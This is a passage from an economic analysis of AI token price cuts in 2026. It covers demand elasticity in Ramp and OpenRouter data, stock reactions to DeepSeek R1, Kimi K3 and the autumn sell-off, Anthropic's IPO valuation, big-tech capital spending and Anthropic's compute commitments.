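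As the first section described, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, but this explains only a small part of its slowdown. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the company's quarterly growth as 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Given first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, those rates imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third. Adding back $600 million would raise third-quarter growth only to about 50%. The Opus price cut had little time to affect these figures, since Anthropic made it on 22 September, just over a week before the quarter ended. The $600 million may also leave out extra tokens that customers bought because of the lower prices, in which case the net loss was smaller.

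Contract discounts may have brought in few extra sales. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card company Ramp, has heard from businesses that customers have more bargaining power than sellers in these negotiations. He writes in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that the contracts "could contribute to price cuts without driving additional volume".

### When spending stopped growing

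Ramp's data give the clearest view of the autumn, because they record what businesses paid.

| Period | Spending on tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, on the month before | +42% | not given |
| August and September together | +1.5% | not given |
| October, on the month before | +1.65% | −21% |
| Week ending 15 November, on a month earlier | +12% | −11% |

The figures for July to September come from UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which retells a TechCrunch report, and the later figures come from two Freedom Bunker articles (2026). Ramp's October letter confirms "virtually no growth" in August and September, but its 1.5% figure compares early October with an August peak. The exact growth rate for those two months is therefore doubtful, but growth did stop abruptly.

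On 18 November, Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months. The clip spread while investors were already selling AI shares. But customers spent slightly more in October than in September even though the price was 21% lower, so they must have bought about 29% more tokens. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of 1.07. The mid-November figures imply about 2. OpenRouter's estimates followed a similar path, falling from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to late November, according to udn.

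These values are all at least 1, but they probably overstate the response to price because they appear to include growth in tokens that would have happened anyway. If usage on Ramp would have risen by 10% in October at unchanged prices, the elasticity that month was about 0.67, and the price cuts reduced spending. The same objection applies to a claim by Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, who told Yeni Şafak that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. Spending would not fall if usage grew at least tenfold, but that growth could have other causes, and the labs might have earned far more from it without the cut.

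When customers switch to cheaper models, the average price falls without any price cut, which also distorts the estimates. Caching has a similar effect. Agents resend long stretches of text that providers charge little to process again, so a rising share of cached text raises the token count and lowers the average price without anyone responding to a discount. Freedom Bunker reports that cached text made up over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter.

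Ramp's flat months do not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's 45% quarterly growth. If spending was 100 in June, a 42% jump in July and two flat months give an average of about 143 for the quarter, so the quarterly total looks strong even though growth stopped after July. OpenAI also said that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, a figure that includes sales to consumers and foreign customers, which Ramp's data do not cover. The labs' total revenue was therefore still well above its level in the spring.

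### Whose spending the data cover

Ramp tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses that use its cards and software. Ramp (2026) considers surveys unreliable and prefers payment records, which are indeed hard to exaggerate. But its customers are unusual in that many are technology companies, as Inc. Russia (2026) notes. It reports that about 56% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in August, whereas only 22% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they used it. Paying for AI and reporting its use are different measures, but the gap is large. Ramp's data also leave out consumers and companies abroad, and a business that buys Claude through its Amazon or Google cloud account may show up as paying for cloud services.

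One per cent of firms account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). In the sample of 70,000 firms, that is about 700 companies, most of them backed by venture capital. Their spending depends partly on how easily they can raise money, which has little to do with the price of tokens. UA.News reports that spending was still rising at the median company, but that company pays only $12 to $15 per employee a month.

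Estimates for the top 1% are also unstable. Ramp first put their July spending at about $7,400 per employee, then raised it to $7,976 when late transactions came in and to $9,873 after adding more AI vendors. The revisions did not eliminate the August drop, which was 9.7% in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) and works out to about 13% on the later numbers. By October, the group was spending a record $10,199 per employee.

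OpenRouter counts every token that passes through it and records which model produced it, but its data have a different bias. YipitData (2026) describes OpenRouter's users as probably price-sensitive and often looking for the most tokens for their money. They can also change models far more easily than a company that has built one supplier's tools into its work. More than half of usage came from outside the United States in 2025, according to Buteau. The data exclude subscriptions and everything that customers buy directly from a lab. OpenRouter's users spend $23 million a week, or about $300 million a quarter, which is less than 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as estimated above. Its elasticity estimates describe the customers most likely to respond to a discount, so an estimate close to 1 is a worse sign for the labs on OpenRouter than on Ramp.

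Some published indexes do not separate price from quantity. Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell by almost 20%. The Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) explains that the drop could reflect lower list prices, a move to cheaper models or weaker demand. It also reports that total spending roughly doubled in a year, although token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. This supports the view that cheaper AI raises total spending, at least up to that summer.

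### Saturation, cheaper substitutes or a pause

Glyman attributes the stall to models having become good enough. He argued that if accounting needs a model with an IQ of 120, a company gains little by paying for 150. Ramp's figures also suggest that adoption is leveling off. The share of its customers that pay for AI rose by only 0.62 percentage points in September, and Kharazian thinks growth will now have to come from heavier use by those that already pay.

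Demand for tokens was not saturated, since customers bought about 29% more of them in October. A narrower version of the saturation idea fits better, that businesses want more AI but not always the best AI. Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest, and these companies are the most likely to know which jobs a cheap model can do. Some have made standard models the default for all staff. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell in late summer, as the previous section described, but was still higher than at the start of July.

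The amount of work that employees can supervise may also limit demand, because a lower token price doesn't give them more hours to check the results. In Ramp's data, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Ramp's economists reasoned that the weekend share would grow if agents worked around the clock without people. Agents have used more tokens than people on OpenRouter since February, but this is consistent with the drop in Sunday's share, because an agent that an employee starts on a weekday morning counts as weekday use.

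Cheaper substitutes explain more of the stall in spending than of the stall in token use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence, so a customer who switches must use ten times as many tokens to spend as much as before. On OpenRouter, open-weight models account for about 60% of tokens but only 26% of spending. They matter less to the companies in Ramp's data, where only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use the routing platforms that offer them. Most of the substitution there was from the labs' expensive models to their own cheaper ones, such as Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series.

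Kharazian puts most weight on more efficient models and price cuts at the frontier. Budgets may have strengthened their effect. UA.News reports that businesses have begun to set spending limits for employees. A team that always spends its full allowance has an elasticity of exactly 1, because a 21% price cut lets it buy 27% more tokens for the same money. This is very close to what happened on Ramp in October. If many companies work this way, spending will grow when managers next raise budgets, however quickly prices fall before then.

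The flat spending may also be a temporary pause. Kharazian at first suspected summer holidays, but dropped this explanation because token use kept rising while spending stood still. A delay in adoption could still explain a pause, because a price cut lowers the bill at once, while a company may need months to find and build new uses for cheaper tokens. Elasticity should therefore be lower right after a cut than a year later. The record spending by the top 1% in October and the 12% rise to mid-November fit this explanation. Glyman also said that AI spending might be at a "local maxima for now" until new models create new uses. One good week is weak evidence of a recovery, particularly when the measured growth in Ramp's token spending varies so much with the dates chosen, from 1.65% in October to 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October.

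## How stock markets and private valuations reprice AI companies

Share prices react to a cost shock within days, long before anyone has data on what customers spend. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect for many years ahead. If they expect profits to grow at a steady rate, a company is worth roughly

*value = (M × s × m) / (r − g)*

Here *M* is what customers will spend on this kind of product next year, *s* is the company's share of that market, and *m* is the fraction of its revenue left as profit. *r* is the yearly return investors demand, and *g* is the yearly profit growth they expect.

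The formula is too simple to value a young lab, but it shows why prices swing so widely. Suppose a chipmaker will earn $100 billion next year, and investors demand a 10% return and expect 5% growth. The company is worth $2 trillion. If bad news lowers expected growth to 4%, its value falls 17% to $1.67 trillion, even if it has lost no orders. A rise in interest rates that lifts *r* to 11% has the same effect.

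Cheaper AI affects different parts of this formula for different companies. For a chipmaker, it mostly affects *M*, which falls if people need fewer chips and rises if lower prices lead them to use much more AI. A company that buys AI gets a higher profit margin. If it makes $20 of profit on $100 of sales and spends $10 on tokens, halving the token price raises its profit by 25%, at least until competitors with the same saving lower their own prices. A lab that sells a similar model may have to cut its prices to match a rival's. If it has $100 of revenue and $90 of costs, a 5% price cut halves its profit and a 10% cut eliminates it. The lab may also lose customers.

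### Measuring the reaction

An event-window return is the change in a share's price over the few days around a piece of news. Taboga uses it to compare the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, measuring from the close of the first day in each window to the close of the last:

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
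| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no figure | −1.8% |

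The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and let people bet on a company's value before it goes public. Taboga warns that thin trading may make futures prices less informative than share prices. The first window runs from a Friday to a Monday and covers one day of trading, while the second covers two.

These returns reflect everything investors learned in those days. Earnings season overlapped both windows, and the second also overlapped the US–Iran war and a wider fall in chip shares. Other news could have hidden part of a model's effect or exaggerated it, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls as even an upper limit on the releases' effects.

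A fuller event study would subtract the part of a share's movement that usually goes with the rest of the market:

*abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return*

A share's beta (*β*) measures how strongly it normally moves with the market. Taboga doesn't adjust for market moves, but a rough adjustment is possible. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* gives Nvidia a beta of 2.247, so a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would normally bring Nvidia down about 3.4%. This leaves 13.6 percentage points of its January 2025 fall unexplained, but only 1.2 points of its July 2026 fall. These numbers are approximate, because the beta dates from November 2026 and Nvidia is itself a large part of the S&P 500. Still, they suggest that investors saw R1 as major news about Nvidia and K3 as minor news.

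### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for chips

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly a week later, after outside analyses and data on its adoption had circulated. DeepSeek had published the training cost that alarmed investors even earlier, in its report on V3 on 27 December 2024. The delay suggests that investors took time to notice the news or to believe it. It also makes the choice of period over which to measure the market's reaction a matter of judgement.

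Nvidia's shares closed at $118.50 on 27 January. The company had lost over $589 billion in market value that day, then the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3, and investors assumed the whole industry could make similar savings. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek's approach really was better, the world might need fewer chips, power plants and large data centres. Nvidia replied that R1 showed the value of letting models reason for longer, which takes many Nvidia chips.

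The gains and losses fit this reading quite well. Chipmakers' shares fell sharply, while shares in Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, rose 1.9%. Bad news about the economy would not normally hurt a supplier and help its customer. But Alphabet and Microsoft also buy very large numbers of chips, and their shares fell, perhaps because investors thought R1 threatened their own AI products.

Nvidia's shares more than recovered, reaching a record close of $239.24 on 6 October 2026, about twice their price on the day of the crash. By then the company's quarterly revenue had grown enormously, as the previous section described. The episode shows that a fall in share prices can be a poor forecast of chip demand. It doesn't prove that investors were foolish in January 2025, since they could not know how many tokens agents would use a year later, and Jacobsen's warning applied only if DeepSeek's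 claims were true and general.

### Kimi K3 and the number of suppliers

Investors reacted at once to K3, although it came with no claim of unusually cheap training. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as it had in the R1 window, but the worst losses were at two other Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Because of these losses, Taboga interprets K3 as news of another credible supplier rather than of a cheaper technology.

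Zhipu and MiniMax had the most to lose from such a supplier. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they earn money from cloud services, advertising, phones and many other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent barely fell, and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%. Moonshot AI, the maker of K3, was soon reported to be seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, around 100 times its $300 million in annual recurring revenue.

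The American results fit less well with Taboga's theory that a large existing business protects a company. Alphabet should have been among the safest, since it has a search engine, a cloud business and an enormous number of users, but it fell 6.5%, more than Nvidia or the OpenAI futures. Taboga correctly notes that Alphabet and Meta fell far less than Zhipu and MiniMax, but his theory doesn't explain why Microsoft lost only 0.5%, though earnings season might.

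### The fall of autumn 2026

Chip shares were already falling when K3 appeared. The main American chip index was up 106.6% for the year in mid-June but only 18.7% by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. The index therefore fell about 43% between those dates. Nvidia and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite held up longer, with both reaching records on 6 October.

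From 6 October to 4 November, Nvidia lost 16.3% while the S&P 500 lost 1.6%. The larger shocks began on 5 November, when companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* reports that Nvidia fell 9.3% that day and the chipmakers AMD and Micron fell over 17%. finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 16* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) describe further falls, and The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) describes the rebound.

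| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −5.5% | −9.3% | Democrats had won Congress two days earlier |
| 16 November | −2.5% | −4.1% | Leadership crisis at Nvidia; bond yields rising |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −13.8% | Anthropic's second day of trading |
| 25 November, late morning | −3.8% | −8.7% | Proposed US tariffs on 14 trading partners |
| 1 December | +1.3% | +2.8% | Third day of recovery for the S&P 500 |

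By 20 November the Nasdaq was a fifth below its record, and Nvidia had lost almost half its value, or $2.7 trillion, according to an Economist article translated in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Nvidia's share price was then about $126, only slightly above its low after R1. On 1 December it was still about 34% below its October record. Some stocks were still recovering on 3 December, when AMD and Micron each gained over 5%, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* (2026).

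### Why AI shares fell

Election results may not explain the fall on 5 November, because they were already known on 4 November, when the S&P 500 had its best day in three months. Many reports still blamed politics. Several Democratic candidates had campaigned against new data centres, and investors feared that tighter rules would slow construction. International Business Times notes that there were no reports of customers cancelling Nvidia orders. The election also can't explain why Nvidia had been falling since early October. Nvidia's 9.3% loss on 5 November was about what its beta would predict from the fall in the S&P 500, but its October loss was over four times as large as predicted.

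Interest rates are a weak explanation for the two worst days. Fear of higher rates would normally have raised bond yields, but the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell to 4.84% on 5 November, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Plummet As AI Concerns Resurface, Nasdaq Plunges Into Correction Territory*. Delo's article lists government bonds among the few investments that gained in the November rout, which means their yields fell. This evidence doesn't rule out some effect from rates, because investors selling shares tend to buy bonds, which lowers yields.

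Interest rates are a better explanation for the middle of the month, when the yield reached 5.15% and traders expected the US central bank to raise its rate in December. For a company worth 20 times next year's profit, the formula above gives *r* − *g* as 5%. Adding the 0.31-point rise in yields between 5 and 16 November would lower the company's value by about 6%, much less than the total fall.

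The tariff proposal came on 25 November, after the two largest drops, so it can explain only losses late in the month. Trump had also threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad, but Delo's article dismisses this as a cause because traders had learned to ignore such threats.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in mid-November and returned about ten days later. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Worst Week Since 2020* also mentions a congressional summons over chip exports and a reported investigation of Nvidia's accounts. These problems may explain why Nvidia fell 13.8% on 20 November, when funds that track the chip industry fell about 8%, but they don't explain why the whole industry fell. A crisis at Nvidia alone should have helped AMD, its main competitor, yet finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Nov. 13* (2026) reports that AMD was down almost 10% around midday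 on 13 November. Nvidia's shares also kept falling after it published results and sales forecasts far above expectations on 17 November.

The remaining explanation is doubt that customers will ever pay enough for AI to justify its cost. Just before the market turned, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed out a contradiction in analysts' forecasts. Analysts who follow technology companies expected AI suppliers' annual cash flow to double between 2025 and 2028, to about $2.4 trillion, while those who follow the customers, in all other industries, expected only modest growth. The suppliers will earn much less than forecast unless their customers earn much more than analysts expect.

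Valuations suggest that investors moved towards the second possibility. A year or so earlier, chipmakers had traded at nearly 35 times their expected profit for the next 12 months. By late November they traded at 10 times, and Nvidia at less than 9. If investors demand a 10% return and a company pays out all its profit, a multiple of 35 implies that they expect profits to grow by about 7% a year indefinitely, while a multiple of 9 implies that they expect profits to shrink by about 1% a year after the first year. Investors apparently still believed the forecasts for 2027 but thought the boom would end soon after.

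Slowing spending by AI customers would be a good reason for such a belief, and the dates roughly fit. Spending on tokens stalled among Ramp's customers in August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models on 22 September, and the Nasdaq peaked two weeks later. But chip shares had started falling in June, before the summer's price cuts. Investors also had reasons to doubt the boom that were unrelated to cheaper tokens. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) cites worries that companies were borrowing faster than their revenue grew. The Business Times also cites "circular financing", in which suppliers invest in their own customers. Cheaper AI was probably one of several causes of the fall, but share prices alone can't show how much it contributed.

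### What Anthropic and OpenAI are worth

Before a lab lists its shares, a few investors set its valuation in occasional funding rounds by agreeing on a price for new shares. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, and it doesn't change between rounds, whatever happens in the market. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic was raising money in December 2025 at a valuation above $300 billion, more than double its valuation a few months earlier.

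Some of these investors are also Anthropic's suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia together planned to invest roughly $15 billion in that round, while Anthropic committed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud service. At the listing in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A supplier can afford to overpay slightly for a customer's shares if the money comes back as orders, so its investment is weaker evidence of a lab's value than an outsider's.

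Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times puts its value at that price at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, which implies about 18 billion shares. The later values below use the same count:

| Time in 2026 | Share price | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
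| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.90 | $1.5 trillion |
| Close, 1 December | $110.76 | $2.0 trillion |

NDTV Profit's *Three Reasons Why US Stock Markets Are Falling* (2026) gives the first day's close. The widely reported $2 trillion debut valuation was based on the opening price, and the shares lost most of that jump within a week. They then gained 35% in four trading days, including 15.9% on 30 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports.

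Anthropic's shares traded at both $81.90 and $110.76 with no change in its published accounts. One reason for such swings is that only about 5% of the company's shares were sold to the public, so a small group of buyers and sellers sets the price for the whole company. Index funds also buy the shares without judging the company's prospects. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. When the shares fell below their offer price, udn attributed the fall in its headline to the failure of the Jevons argument. The shares rebounded a few days later with no comparable change in token spending, which makes that explanation doubtful.

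Over the year, Anthropic's value rose about fivefold, and revenue growth can explain nearly all of the rise. In late 2025 the company expected annualised revenue to double or almost triple to $26 billion in 2026, which suggests it was then roughly $9 billion to $13 billion. Investors in that round therefore paid about 23 to 33 times revenue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The offer price valued the company at 22 times that annual figure, and the opening price at about 30 times. The price war of 2026 had therefore not obviously reduced what investors paid for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, even though the company's quarterly growth had just slowed sharply.

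OpenAI's value is harder to establish because it has not listed. The Tech Portal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was internally discussing a listing at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and Khaleej Times reports that it was considering listing in 2027. Until it lists, the futures in Taboga's study give a daily but unreliable price. The Korea Times expects Anthropic's shares to become the benchmark for the sector, so a fall in their price could lower the price OpenAI can ask investors to pay, even if nothing has changed at OpenAI.

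A lab's share price matters mainly when the lab needs to raise money. At half the offer price, Anthropic would have had to sell twice as many shares to raise the same $81.3 billion, and its existing owners would have kept a smaller part of the company. A mature company that pays for its projects out of profit can more easily ignore a bad month on the stock market.

### Where the profits go

Taboga argues that open-weight models move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them. Customers mostly buy a working service, which includes software that directs the model, access to tools and data, enough chips to answer quickly, and a company they can hold to a contract. Publishing a model's weights gives a competitor none of these, so these parts of the service can stay profitable when the model becomes cheap.

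Suppose a lab sells a batch of tokens for $1 and pays 40 cents for the compute, leaving 60 cents of profit. Competition from an open model then forces the price down to 50 cents. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy two batches and still spend $1. The lab now pays 80 cents for compute and keeps 20 cents. Chip and cloud companies receive twice as much, the lab earns a third as much, and customers get twice the tokens for their money. To keep its old profit, the lab would have to sell six batches, which requires an elasticity of about 2.6. Most estimates for 2026 in the previous section were between 1 and 2.

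In this example, some of the profit moves to suppliers and some goes to customers as lower prices. Whether the industry as a whole keeps its profits depends on how much chip and cloud companies earn on the extra orders. Taboga's claim can therefore hold for the industry even if a lab that sells only models goes bankrupt. He acknowledges this risk for companies that depend too heavily on the model itself.

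Share prices don't support the stronger claim that total profits survive. A broad index of world technology shares fell by more than 4% in both windows, so investors at first expected the industry to lose value overall. If they had expected only a transfer between companies, losses and gains would have roughly cancelled out in the index. Nvidia's later sales suggest investors were too pessimistic after R1. For K3, the general fall in chip shares makes it impossible to tell whether they were too pessimistic.

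The history of open-source software is more encouraging for Taboga. In the 1990s, software companies feared that free programs would wipe out their profits. Microsoft eventually sold cloud services that run Linux, the free operating system it had once fought, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free rival to its main database product. Demand for related products and services grew enough to offset the losses. But volunteers wrote much of that software, whereas a frontier model needs an expensive training run, as Taboga acknowledges. If nobody can profit from the model, profits from another part of the business have to fund the next one.

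Customer loyalty may also stop protecting labs quickly. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, although open models reached about 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs handled only 23%. The change is very large, though the two figures cover different sets of models and OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. The software company Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

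Anthropic and Nvidia both rose by about a quarter between the close on 20 November and 1 December, so the market's recovery does not settle whether labs or chipmakers will do better. Anthropic should have risen more if investors had decided that value was moving from chips to models, and Nvidia should have risen more if they feared cheap models most.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that on 1 December Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo, Nvidia released new models including Nemotron 4, and both companies' shares rose. Most AI shares rose that day, so the releases may have had little to do with the gains. Still, both companies have good reason to give models away, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips, which Nvidia sells, and often a cloud service, which Amazon sells. Anthropic rents most of its compute from others,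 so it can't make up in chip or cloud sales what it loses when models get cheaper.

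## How investment plans and compute contracts respond

Many investors who sold chip shares in January 2025 expected R1 to shrink data-centre budgets. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have the largest of these budgets and tell investors what they plan to spend, so the prediction is easy to check.

Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon did not react to R1 by planning to spend less. Microsoft had announced on 3 January 2025, before R1, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June. Meta set a budget of $60–65 billion on 24 January, after R1's release but before the crash, and repeated it with its results five days later. Alphabet announced about $75 billion on 4 February, when analysts had expected around $58 billion, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion two days later.

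On Microsoft's earnings call, Nadella argued again that cheaper AI would greatly increase demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the same had happened in cloud computing, where customers responded to lower prices by building more and spending more in total. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending, but he expected a large stock of chips to be an advantage anyway, because Meta had billions of users to serve.

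The four companies then raised their spending plans. CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025) gives their higher forecasts from October 2025. They spent over $400 billion that year. In April 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) has the latest figures.

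| | Early 2025, for 2025 | October 2025, for 2025 | April 2026, for 2026 | November 2026, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91–93 billion | $180–190 billion | $200 billion |
| Amazon | $100 billion | no figure | no figure | $220 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $125–145 billion | $150 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion (year to June) | no figure | no figure | $175 billion |
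| **All four** | **$315–320 billion** | no figure | **up to $725 billion** | **$745 billion** |

The prediction was therefore wrong, as spending rose sharply instead of falling. This doesn't show that R1 caused the increase. The companies might have spent even more if models had stayed expensive, and there is no way to check.

Some of the extra money also went to higher prices rather than more compute. Meta attributed part of its April increase to higher component prices. If servers become 25% more expensive, a company must spend 25% more to buy the same number.

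Demand was the reason executives gave most often. Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026) reports that when Alphabet raised its 2026 plan by $15 billion in July, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand still exceeded the company's capacity after three years of heavy investment. She added that suppliers had delivered capacity faster than expected. Alphabet has good evidence of demand because by April customers had signed cloud contracts for more than $460 billion of future work. Meta sells no cloud services, and Zuckerberg admitted that he had no "very precise plan" for its AI products. Fear of falling behind probably explains more of Meta's spending than demand does, and cheaper models do little to reduce that fear.

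### Since the autumn sell-off

Alphabet reported its results on 28 October 2026, three weeks after the Nasdaq's peak. It left its 2026 forecast unchanged and said spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September, about 30% more than a year earlier but over $5 billion less than analysts had expected, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. A shortfall in one quarter may only mean that equipment arrived late. The four companies together spent about $209 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial commentator 资本记事 (2026), in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估*.

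These results came out before the 5 November crash, so they can't show how the companies responded to it. The companies' next regular chance to change their plans is in early 2027, when they report fourth-quarter results.

Some companies have already made smaller cutbacks, mostly at the expense of "neoclouds", specialist firms that borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is reducing its neocloud suppliers to a few key ones while building more capacity of its own. It also reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in November. Large companies can make such changes without cutting their headline budgets, because renting less and building more leaves capital expenditure the same or higher.

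Funding may limit the next increase in spending. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, but it spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the same quarter. It still had $265 billion in cash and securities, so it can afford many such quarters. But LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would depend on lenders and shareholders for the difference, so a fall in the markets would affect their plans more than it would have in 2025.

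### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Labs that rent their compute have less freedom than Alphabet because they've already committed to much of their future spending in contracts. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they include different contracts.

| Published total | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Firm deals with Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) |
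| $518 billion | A slightly earlier version of those four deals, plus up to $84.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit, xAI, and $20 billion with AMD |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $807 billion | Contracts with seven suppliers worth $637 billion, plus up to $150 billion for Google's chips and $20 billion with AMD |
| $895.4 billion | Contractual obligations on 30 September, without the plans for Google's chips and AMD |
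| $900.9 billion | The updated figure of 10 November |

The breakdowns of the $417 billion, $518 billion and $807 billion totals are inferences, but the parts add up to within $1 billion of each total. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes the draft prospectus that is the source for the firm deals and the $518 billion plan. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) gives the range with reserved capacity.

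MarketWatch estimated the $807 billion because Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the October filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the named contracts at $637 billion, and the two uncertain plans bring the total to $807 billion.

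Anthropic completed the table on 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that the $895.4 billion leaves out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts. That figure is larger than MarketWatch's total even though it excludes about $170 billion that MarketWatch counted. It is also about $258 billion more than the $637 billion of named contracts. Long data-centre leases probably account for part of that difference, since Anthropic has taken a 20-year lease on a campus in Kentucky and some of its payments run to 2045. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the small update of 10 November.

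Some of the larger total is less binding than the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX among the main commitments, but Anthropic can end most of that arrangement early. The $895.4 billion better reflects the size of Anthropic's plans, but $417 billion is closer to what it would owe its main suppliers in a bad year.

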